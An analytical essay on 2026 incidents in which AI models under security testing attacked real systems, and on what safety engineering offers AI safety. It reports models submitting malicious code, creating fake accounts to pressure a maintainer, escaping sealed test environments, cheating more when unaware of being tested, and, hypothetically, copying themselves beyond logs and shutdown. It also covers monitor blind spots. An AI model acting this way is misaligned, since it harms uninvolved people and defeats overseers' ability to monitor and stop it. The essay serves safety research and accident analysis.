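Anthropic says the open connection resulted from a misunderstanding with Irregular. An investigator would want to know what each company thought the other was checking, because two careful organisations can easily leave something unchecked if each believes the other has checked it.

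The prompt made this worse. The line "You have no internet access" described the environment and did not add a second protection, because it was true only while the environment was sealed. When the seal failed, the line became false too, and it gave the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. This is a common-cause failure, like the billing company's reviewer who trusted the altered tests. An instruction not to use the internet would have applied whether or not the connection was open.

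Two of the incidents involved other flaws in the test setup. In one, the test environment shut down the research model's target after 24 hours, but the model kept running with nothing legitimate to attack. In the other, the Opus 4.6 model recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end the run. The command failed because Anthropic's harness, the software that runs a model and carries out its commands, was misconfigured. The model tried seven more times. By trying to end the run, it was reporting the problem to its controllers, but nobody received the report.

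A working way to give up might have prevented at least one of the intrusions. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an explicit option to give up, the model took it every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In the original run, which lacked that option, the model did stop attacking the real company, but this may have been luck. In replays from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

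CAST also explains a training decision more fully. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that taught it to accept failure when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and one without. Anthropic chose the version without these tasks because employees found it much more usable. That version had done slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake. A CAST investigator would find it more useful to know that the tests could not have revealed the mistake, because Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that mixed real and simulated signs and had no solution within its scope.

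The most important weakness in the structure as a whole was probably that the danger had grown faster than the precautions. When Anthropic began running these evaluations in February 2025, a range full of fictional companies would have seemed low-risk, because a weaker model could have done little with the same open connection. In April 2026, the company started a large effort to harden its security because its models had become so capable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run with outside partners.

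CAST is less informative about the model itself. Irregular and Anthropic lacked feedback, but Mythos 5 received plenty and explained it away. An investigator could record this as a flawed process model, but would need the alignment researchers' experiments to find out why the evidence didn't change Mythos 5's beliefs.

### The UK institute's replays

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July 2026. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a security test and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's security team discovered the problem after noticing unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

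Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the models had internet access in this case because AISI had deliberately provided it, as was its standard practice, and not because of a misconfigured connection. The assessment also reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet. The tasks were also misconfigured and had no apparent solution. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against deceiving people.

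Mythos 5's reasoning during the incident referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", which suggests it acted as it did because it thought they were not real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Another program simulated the responses to the model's actions, so the replays could not harm anyone.

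After about four such edits, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the rate of attacks did not fall, and with 16 edits the model still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Correcting the model's false belief changed its answers but not its actions, so the belief was not the whole explanation for the attacks. In control terms, a flawed process model is not enough to explain the behaviour, and the way the model chose its actions is also suspect. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where, by their own answers, attacking would harm real people.

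The replays don't rule out that belief played a part. A model may answer a direct question correctly and still reason from a different assumption while absorbed in a task. Mythos 5 often called the maintainer simulated, on poor grounds. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. The replays were also simulations, so a model that noticed this would have been right to conclude that nobody was at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

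The replays also don't establish what happened in Anthropic's four incidents. The people running Anthropic's tests had told the models something false, while AISI's models had internet access by design. Only one of the four incidents involved Mythos 5. More importantly, the replays of Anthropic's own incidents produced different results.

| Replay | What researchers added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
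| Mythos 5, AISI's incident | Up to 16 edits saying or suggesting that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test | No reduction in attacks |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's incident | Signs that the internet was real | No clear change in behaviour |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's incident | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
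| Internal research model | A statement, inserted into its reasoning, that the target was real | It always stopped, compared with 5.5% of the time before |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | It engaged with the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It engaged with the target in 23% of replays, mostly just reading |

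The research model's beliefs about reality clearly mattered. For Opus 4.7, the important belief was about permission. Better evidence that the company was real made no difference because the model already believed it was. The Mythos 5 results are harder to interpret. The model ignored hints in both incidents, but a plain statement stopped the original attack in one and not in the other. The two research teams gave it this information in different places and at different stages of different attacks, so their methods may partly explain the difference. Anthropic did not replay the Opus 4.6 run.

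### What each account would change

The most obvious system remedy is to seal the test environment and check the seal before every run. Anthropic believes this would have prevented all four of its incidents, whatever was wrong with the models. Preventing AISI's would also have required changing the test's design, because the connection was intentional. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment by exploiting a flaw nobody knew about, so a seal that has contained one model may still fail with another.

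Anthropic now also asks outside testers to confirm that each task has a solution, state what is in scope, phrase limits as instructions, and monitor every run so that they can stop it. These precautions would fit a CAST report. A CAST investigator would probably also recommend making one named person responsible for the boundary between the two companies' work and giving the model a tested way to end a run and alert a human.

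The alignment account leads to changes in training. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with another version trained from the same midway point on a wider set of tasks about respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower means less biased reasoning, the other version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. They still suggest that training helps but is far from a substitute for containment.

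Training also matters in settings that a CAST report on these incidents might never cover. Anthropic gave its models simulated software, data and infrastructure tasks that they could not complete without crossing the boundary of their environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. If a company using a model like Mythos 5 sealed its security tests and changed nothing else, its everyday coding agents would still try to cross such boundaries.

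Designing monitoring requires both accounts of the incidents. A safety engineer would recommend a monitor because the controllers lacked feedback, and Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors would have caught them. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%. But the same monitor caught the research model's intrusion mainly because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would have exposed Mythos 5's intrusion but probably concealed the research model's. This supports running one monitor with access to the reasoning and another without it.

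## Whether alignment research neglected safety engineering

Some remedies for the 2026 incidents, such as checking that a test environment is sealed and giving a machine a tested way to stop, resemble precautions that hazardous industries adopted long ago. Critics of AI safety research argue that it could have learned much more from those industries, and much earlier. They make three charges, each of which needs its own evidence.

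| Charge | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers did not read safety engineering | Influential papers that never cite it | Early citations, reviews and courses |
| They gave new names to its ideas | An older version of the same idea, with a method that works on AI | Something important in the new idea that the older one lacks |
| They borrowed its words without its methods | Papers on "failure modes" or "safety cases" that skip the steps engineers attach to those words | Work that carries out the steps |

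### What alignment researchers had read

Amodei, Olah and colleagues set much of the field's early technical agenda with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They knew some of the mathematics of safe control, but their references show no sign of the work on operators, managers and hazards. The 170 references include no text on hazard analysis and nothing by Leveson, whose main book had appeared four years earlier. They did cite formal proofs about aircraft collision avoidance and traffic control, and called the aircraft work "impressive and successful", but doubted that it would transfer because such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. They also drew on reachability analysis, a control engineering technique for keeping a system where it can always return to a safe region.

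One reference list can't show that a whole field neglected safety engineering, but one person's impression suggests that the gap was common. In *Talk: Key Issues In Near-Term AI Safety Research*, Englander (2020) told alignment researchers about a separate community that works on safety engineering and on testing and verifying autonomous systems. Englander described it as much larger and more established than AI safety, and kept meeting AI safety researchers who had never heard of it.

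In the same year, the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest for the field, published a long review of Leveson's book by Rohin Shah. Shah enjoyed the book and expected its ideas about constraints and control to help people think about AI's effects on society, but he thought they would help less with technical alignment. He had read it because Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, recommended it.

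Achiam's own complaint was about rejection rather than ignorance. In 2021, Achiam called the "wholesale rejection" of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise very smart people had made. Achiam argued that the practices common in other engineering professions would be enough to make AI safe. A year later, Achiam proposed writing hundreds of pages specifying how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error was acceptable.

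The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes quotes both remarks in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* and admits to the rejection. Byrnes was familiar with the discipline, having worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles, but thinks that nobody could write such a specification for an AI system that founds and runs companies. Byrnes also calls the engineers' practices the bare minimum for getting a system to work the first time in a new situation, and hopes that AI developers will eventually find an equivalent. "Wholesale" therefore seems too strong even for someone who admits to the rejection. Byrnes reports, with regret, that some people worried about extinction have started working towards such specifications, so Achiam's proposal has gained some support.

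Evidence that alignment researchers read safety engineering is much easier to find from about 2022. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) lists 13 works that connect AI safety with safety engineering, eight of them from 2022 or 2023. However, several are by the critics themselves, including Dobbe, Khlaaf and Rismani. Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety has a chapter on safety engineering, covering design principles such as redundancy, least privilege and fail-safe defaults. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a systematic review, cites a handbook of system safety and a 2004 paper that Leveson co-wrote. A yearly count of alignment papers' citations to safety engineering would be better evidence than any of these examples.

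The UK's AI Security Institute applied Leveson's work in 2024 to model the risk of losing control of AI. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former staff member that shares its title with Leveson's book, describes how the team started from one of Leveson's generic diagrams of who controls whom when a company develops and operates a hazardous system. The essay then examines whether each controller can sense, understand, decide and act. For example, a company that deploys an agent senses the agent's actions mainly through logs, so it would miss them if the logs were forged or if a copy of the agent ran where nobody keeps logs. One reader replied that they had hoped for years that someone would take up this approach, which suggests it was still unusual.

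A systems safety engineer who also campaigns on existential risk reports repeatedly hearing serious doubts, in talks with AI organisations, that system safety applied to their work, and knew of no meaningful use of it in AI safety. The engineer doesn't name the organisations, and the suggestion that there is no meaningful use is too sweeping now that researchers have applied STPA to coding agents and leading developers have begun to require or plan safety cases. The engineer also thinks that many traditional safety professionals underestimate how new the alignment problem is, or refuse to recognise AI risk at all.

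Safety engineers have made similar complaints about their own profession. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, a 2024 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor wrote that perhaps one or two of the people they knew in a standards effort had any experience of AI before the effort began. The contributor compared this to telling people how to build compilers without understanding how to parse a formal language. Some safety engineers did have long experience of AI. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), for example, comes from engineers who first wrote about assuring AI more than 35 years earlier. But an alignment researcher in 2016 might have struggled to find a safety engineer who knew machine learning well.

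The criticism that alignment researchers did not read safety engineering is fair to the 2016 agenda and probably to many individuals, but it poorly describes the field since 2022.

### What the 2016 agenda missed

Reading more safety engineering would have mattered only if it had changed what researchers noticed. Raji and Dobbe tested this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024, first circulated in 2020) by applying three problems from the 2016 agenda to real cases.

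One problem was safe exploration, preventing a system from doing harm while it learns. In March 2018, an Uber car collecting data on public roads killed a woman who was crossing away from a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and its operator had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators found that Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but "rarely did so", and traced this to an inadequate safety culture. Raji and Dobbe point out that everyone expected a test car's software to make mistakes, so the important question is why the safeguards failed.

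That is a strong objection to how Amodei and colleagues define an accident, which is when a designer has a task in mind and the system produces "harmful and unexpected results". This definition focuses on the gap between the designer's intention and the system's behaviour. It fits the Uber crash badly because the company knew its car would sometimes fail and had set up a safeguard that its managers neglected.

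Raji and Dobbe are less convincing about cancer care. A Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson to recommend cancer treatments. Privacy law made patient records unavailable, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe describe a new drug that changed lung cancer guidelines in 2018 after a trial with only four lung cancer patients, too few to change Watson's recommendations. They write that the programme shut down as a result, but their source for the shutdown dates from 2017, before the guidelines changed. The case still illustrates the danger of training on a substitute for real practice, which the 2016 agenda had already described under scalable oversight.

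The cases show that the agenda could not explain some accidents by itself. They don't show that it was wrong about the problems it covered, and Amodei and colleagues had limited it to accidents that come from machine learning. None of the cases involves a system that games its objective. Raji and Dobbe also chose the cases to fit the agenda's definitions, so the cases cannot show how often accidents have organisational causes.

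In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) claims more broadly that seven lessons from Leveson's book "have yet to be absorbed" by researchers and policymakers. The claim is based on a scan of the literature, with no count given. Dobbe argues for the lessons themselves in more detail. For example, developers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs meet some measure of fairness. But if police already patrol certain neighbourhoods too heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become the data for the next version. Checking the model alone would not reveal this loop.

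Dobbe also lists what a controller needs to keep a process safe: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and an accurate model of what it controls. Dutch authorities lacked several of these when they wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a system that classified people by risk. In Dobbe's analysis, the system used illegitimate inputs, ignored how accusations affected families, and had no constraint against unjustified accusations. This is a good argument for using system safety in government, but weak evidence that alignment researchers neglected safety engineering, since they did not build the system.

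### Borrowed words

AI researchers have sometimes borrowed safety engineering's terms without its methods. Many AI papers list "failure modes" without tracing their causes and effects, and Feakins and colleagues found that early safety cases for AI lacked a consistent way of identifying hazards.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) adds a third example, the International AI Safety Report, whose first edition was written for governments by 96 experts. The report defines system safety much as engineers do, and says near the start of its section on managing risk that AI needs this approach, but its executive summary and recommendations omit the idea. Its glossary defines a "system" as one or more models combined with parts such as an interface and content filters, which leaves out the user. It defines an AI system's safety as the property of avoiding harmful outputs.

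Dobbe concludes that the report confuses safety with reliability, and gives two examples of the difference. A face recognition system can be accurate every time and still help a government persecute a minority. A weather model can often be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots get fresh measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. The glossary's definition would miss both points. Dobbe's criticism is easy to check because it concerns what a published document includes. However, many people from a wide range of fields wrote the report, so alignment researchers are not solely responsible for its omissions.

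Other researchers have borrowed the method too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) starts from defence in depth, the engineering practice of layering protections so that one can fail without disaster. It lists ways alignment techniques might fail, then checks which techniques each could affect. If two techniques fail under the same conditions, using both adds little protection, just as the billing company gains little from a second checker that misses the same errors as the first. The STPA studies of AI also borrow the method. Of the three charges, that of borrowing only words has the best support, but it is becoming less true.

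### Whether AI safety should be a branch of engineering

Some critics conclude that AI safety should join the older discipline of safety engineering. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* argues that lawmakers could then target observable failures without settling arguments about superintelligence, and could borrow from the regulation of aircraft and medicines.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose defining AI safety so that work counts only if it uses safety engineering's methods, though they don't object to applying engineers' lessons to AI. They argue that such a definition has to be about methods, because if it meant only that both fields try to prevent harm, the link to engineering would add nothing.

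A definition based on methods would exclude some of the field's central work. Philosophers ask whether intelligent agents with almost any goal would have reasons to seek power, and engineering methods are not the best way to find out. The definition would also exclude research on what alignment should mean and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. Funders and governments might then ignore useful research because of its methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer to count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as part of the field, and to judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent.

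They may draw engineering too narrowly. Leveson's version of system safety, which Dobbe quotes, includes political processes, managers' attitudes and the effects of the legal system. A licensing rule would fit easily into one of Leveson's control structures. But safety engineers themselves are unsure how much their field can cover. Habli and McDermid asked in *AI Safety* whether it could realistically address AI's less tangible moral, social and economic harms. The work on power-seeking would fall outside engineering in either case, and that alone refutes the definition.

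This doesn't answer the charge of neglect. Doctors would be at fault for ignoring statistics even if they didn't consider medicine a branch of it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also give the critics some support by classifying research on badly specified rewards as a kind of hazard identification. If that is right, alignment researchers were doing part of a safety engineer's job, and safety engineering's existing methods might have helped them.

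### Specification gaming: an old problem with a new cause

Engineers knew long before 2016 that software could follow its specification and still cause a disaster. In a passage from *Safeware* (1995) that Dobbe quotes, Leveson warned that software causes the worst trouble when people have no clear idea of what it should do or avoid. Engineers also had methods for finding such gaps, including requirements validation and hazard analysis.

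Amodei and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess. The robot might switch off its own vision, cover the mess with something it can't see through, or hide from people who could tell it about more messes. One precedent they cite is a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, set to design an oscillating circuit, produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

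Requirements reviewers probably would not have predicted that radio, because they look for gaps by imagining how a system will behave. The new term adds the idea that a system searching for a high score can find gaps nobody imagined. This leads to the prediction that a system will get better at finding gaps as it gets better at raising its score. The safety engineer who met with scepticism says that engineers of autonomous machines already design against systems that follow instructions literally and look for boundaries, and that the difference is mostly in the language. This shows that engineers now face the same problem, but not that they had a method for it before AI researchers named it.

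The charge of reinvention fits another item on the 2016 agenda, "negative side effects", better. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that knocks over a vase because it was told only to move a box. They conclude that designers should ask for the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", which is very close to Leveson's idea of a safety constraint. They then looked for a general formula so that designers would not have to list every object the robot should leave alone. Penalising all change would make the robot resist changes made by people as well. Penalising only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing assumes that doing nothing is safe, but a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may hurt someone. Engineers know this as the problem of choosing a safe state, and they solve it separately for each machine.

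The researchers wanted a formula because they expected robots to work in places nobody had analysed. For any particular office, though, a hazard analysis would probably have produced a usable list of constraints much sooner.

### Corrigibility: two halves of one problem

Stopping a machine depends on a person giving the command in time and the machine accepting it. Safety engineers had studied when and whether people give the command for decades, while early alignment researchers mostly studied whether the machine would accept it.

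In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The car had not recognised the truck and did not brake. Raji and Dobbe note that the driver could have overridden the car at any time, so it had what AI researchers call safe interruptibility, but the driver did not intervene. Investigators blamed overreliance on the automation, among other causes, and found that the car's monitoring of steering-wheel contact did not keep drivers engaged.

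Human factors researchers had described this kind of overreliance by 1997, and engineers had ways to deal with it. Dobbe derives two constraints from the crash, neither of which would have come from testing whether the car obeyed its driver. The car must prevent drivers from disengaging for long periods, and it must either detect predictable hazards such as a crossing truck or operate only where missing one cannot endanger anyone.

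Alignment researchers were asking how to keep a machine from learning to resist being stopped. Suppose a warehouse robot receives a reward for each box it delivers, and staff sometimes stop it. Being stopped reduces its reward, so it could learn to avoid the staff or block the switch. Amodei and colleagues cite two 2016 papers on how to design agents that do not learn this, but admit that practical systems were still a long way off. A normal car or a saw with an emergency stop does not raise this question because it learns nothing from being stopped.

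*Engineering a Safer World*, the essay by the former institute researcher, argues that an AI agent can in principle act on every level of the structure that is supposed to control it, not only on the switch. It could trick an operator, sabotage the research meant to oversee it, or influence the politicians who write the rules. Engineers are used to faulty feedback, but they have much less experience with machines that choose their feedback to change what people decide. The machine's part in corrigibility is therefore a new problem, but a company that tests only whether its agent accepts a stop command could still have an accident like the Tesla crash.

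## Whether advanced AI breaks the assumptions of safety engineering

Some alignment researchers who know safety engineering well doubt that it will work on advanced AI. Engineers developed their methods for machines such as valves, aircraft and reactors. According to Barrett and colleagues, traditional hazard analysis has worked best on systems that behave mostly deterministically, do not learn or develop new abilities, and have explicitly programmed objectives. An AI agent may meet none of these conditions.

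The doubts concern five assumptions. Failure-based methods such as FMEA, fault trees and reliability calculations rely on them differently from STAMP, so an objection that invalidates these older methods may barely affect STAMP.

| Assumption | What failure-based methods use it for | What STAMP uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| People can specify what the system should do | Deciding what counts as a failure | Very little; analysts specify what must not happen |
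| Tests resemble real use | Measuring failure rates | Giving controllers accurate feedback |
| The system divides into parts or levels | Listing each part's failures | Placing controllers above what they control |
| Parts do not work against the controls | Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safeguards | Drawing every route by which commands and feedback travel |
| Experience supplies data and second attempts | Estimating probabilities | Finding hazards that the analysts missed |

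### Specifying what the AI should do

Steven Byrnes sets out the case against specification in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* The engineers he used to work with knew exactly what each part had to do. For example, a sensor had to produce a measurement every so many milliseconds, with noise and drift below set limits, as long as its surroundings stayed within a specified range.

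Byrnes then imagines someone who wants an AI system to earn $250 billion the way Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running a company. Nobody gave Bezos a specification in 1994, and nobody could have described Amazon's later cloud computing business in advance, because the idea did not exist yet. An AI founder would likewise be valuable because it would do things its owners had not thought of. It would also make decisions too quickly and on too large a scale for people to check whether they were good.

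One reader pointed out that AI companies already write very long specifications for their chatbots, covering topics such as medical advice and consciousness, and that these documents grow as the models improve. The reader broadly agreed with Byrnes about more advanced AI. Byrnes's objection is therefore strongest for future systems with wide discretion over what they do, and weaker for a chatbot or a coding agent with a narrow job.

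Another reader replied, as a STAMP analyst would, that engineers do not have to specify everything a system does, only the outcomes they want to avoid and the states in which something outside their control could cause them. If a device must not get hit by lightning, the state to prevent is being outside during a thunderstorm, whatever the device is for. Similarly, an analyst who does not know what business an AI founder will invent could still write that it must not be able to commit money its owners cannot recover.

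Byrnes had considered and rejected a similar proposal, that people need to list only what the AI must not do. If the AI has to obey the letter of the list, a clever system that is trying to get things done will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it has to obey the spirit, a one-line list, "Don't do bad things", would work as well as 300 pages, because the unsolved problem is how to make an AI system reliably follow the spirit of any rule.

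This is a good argument against relying on the AI's obedience, but STAMP does not rely on obedience. A bank can enforce a spending limit on an AI founder even if the AI has never read it. But enforced limits have loopholes too. If the bank blocks any payment above $10,000, the AI can still spend $1 million in 100 payments. The owners could add a daily total, but then they would have to consider loans, contracts and promises to pay later. Each new limit also removes some of the freedom that made the AI useful.

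Byrnes's objection nearly rules out methods that need a full specification. Nobody can calculate the reliability of an AI founder, or list its failure modes, without knowing what would count as a failure. STAMP does better because an analyst can start from the losses to be prevented. However, the analyst may miss hazards, and the constraints hold only while something other than the AI enforces them. Byrnes guesses that a workable specification for such a system would describe its motivation or disposition instead of its actions. If so, safety engineers would need alignment researchers to work out how to write and check it.

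### Testing in one place and working in another

A different reader suggested a more modest goal, such as making a language model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry, indoor track. In cold rain at high speed, the same car might work 10% of the time, or never. Byrnes accepted that developers can make a language model very reliable at a specific task in a specific situation. But despite years of work, nobody has built one that people cannot jailbreak (trick into ignoring its rules).

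Older industries also have to send machines to places where they cannot test them. Nobody could test the Parker Solar Probe in the Sun's outer atmosphere before its launch, yet a component that Byrnes's colleagues had worked on performed well there the first time. They had tested it under radiation and heat in the laboratory, and they understood the physics well enough to work out from the results how it would perform near the Sun. Tests in this kind of engineering produce many measurements, and engineers compare each one with a prediction. A mismatch shows that they have misunderstood something, even if the part passed.

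AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting a model's behaviour in a new setting from its behaviour in a test. They have to rely much more on making tests resemble real use, which keeps changing. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues give the example of a company that upgrades the model behind its coding agent. The agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the company's monitors are still tuned to the old model, so for a while they may check for the wrong things even though nothing has broken.

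### Models that recognise tests

Some machines behaved differently under test before advanced AI. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Somebody at Volkswagen had to write that software, whereas language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

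In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. They used 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from, chosen to bring out that model's best performance. Given one random record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model tested did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

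These figures show what models can do when asked. A model may also detect that it is in a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models examined.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety mainly if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues on open-weight models, whose answers hardly changed when researchers added thoughts about being tested to the models'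 reasoning or removed them.

A result from November 2026 suggests that the newest models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) placed two versions of Claude, Fable 5.2 and its predecessor Fable 5.1, in an environment that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The comparison took only a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

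If the figures for Fable 5.2 held more widely, tests would badly understate how often models cheat. Suppose a model cheats at these rates and recognises four-fifths of its tests. Testers would measure a cheating rate of 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34%, or about 12%, while users would see 34%. The gap could be larger, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the added line.

Anthropic's own audit of the closely related Mythos 5.2 supports the same conclusion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it. In 43% of transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic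 for offering little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse.

A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if it expected real consequences, so a test can make it look more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues describe this possibility, the opposite one in which a model behaves better because it recognises a test, and a third in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities. The uncertainty already affects decisions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

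The same paper describes a partial remedy. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which most customers and many outside evaluators do not have. Measuring behaviour in ordinary use, the method that caught Volkswagen, needs no such access, but it works only after people have started using the model.

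This objection affects both families of methods. Failure rates from trials and the clean runs in an assurance case show only how the model behaves under test. STPA's list of hazards still holds because analysts derive it from the design and assume the worst, but the checks on its constraints are more vulnerable. Carlucci and colleagues require safeguards to match a model's actual capabilities, but if the model underperforms when those capabilities are tested, weak safeguards will appear to be enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

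### Levels inside and outside the model

Rohin Shah had doubts about using Leveson's ideas for technical alignment because they rely on a hierarchy, such as a company made up of teams of employees, while alignment researchers often study a single neural network. Shah accepted that a network has levels of a sort. In an image classifier, for instance, the lower levels detect edges and the higher ones detect dogs' faces. But in 2020 nobody had a good language for describing the levels of an advanced AI system, or a way to control the middle ones.

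The usual reply is that neural networks are always used as part of a larger system. Carlucci and colleagues drew a control structure for a coding agent inside an AI company, with a safety and security team at the top, followed by a software engineer, the agent and the company's code. The team can shut down an instance of the agent. Each level gives commands to the one below and receives feedback from it, as in an airline or a chemical plant.

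The reply works for the deployed system, but the levels may be less separate than a diagram suggests. In the same study, one group sets the policies for everything else: the engineers' coding standards, the agent's permissions, the code review rules and the thresholds at which monitors raise an alert. Suppose this group, under pressure to speed up work, grants a few exceptions to the agent's permissions, removes an alert that has never caught anything, and leaves the review rules alone while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they weaken every safeguard at once, so a problem that gets past one is more likely to get past the rest.

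Shah's doubt about the inside of the network is still reasonable, although researchers have made some progress since 2020. The classifiers that detect a model's awareness of tests and the adjustments by Hua and colleagues show that researchers can now read and change some internal states. But they still cannot divide a model into parts with known functions and limits, the way an engineer can divide a pump.

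This problem affects FMEA most, because an analyst who cannot list the system's parts cannot fill in the first column. STAMP can treat the whole model as one controller and draw the levels of control around it, but this gives almost no insight into why the model chooses one action over another. Shah's answer was to work on alignment as a constraint in Leveson's sense, "the AI system tries to do what its operator wants", hoping that society could build other constraints on top of it.

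The hierarchy could also break down. Barrett and colleagues analyzed only a simple arrangement with people above and AI below. They did not fully address systems with many agents or no single controller, controllers that are part human and part AI, or AI that modifies its own training. If an agent helps write the policies that govern it, an analyst can no longer say whether the agent or the policies belong higher in the hierarchy.

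### AI that acts on its controllers

Unlike a valve, which cannot influence its inspector, an AI agent could act on every level of the structure that is supposed to control it. The 2026 essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute concludes that this makes oversight partly a security problem.

The essay describes loss of control as a process in which one breach makes the next one easier. For example, if an agent copies itself to a computer outside the company, the company's logs no longer record everything it does and a shutdown command no longer reaches every copy, so the agent has more time to get into other systems. The first breach could also be a bad decision to deploy a model or a missed chance to pass a law. Automation can weaken oversight even without ill intent, because a company that replaces most of its researchers with AI has fewer people who might object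 or blow the whistle.

Deliberate opposition undermines the probability calculations in failure-based methods. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. That figure applies only to chance failures, because an agent that has learned how to get past each safeguard can defeat all three whenever it tries.

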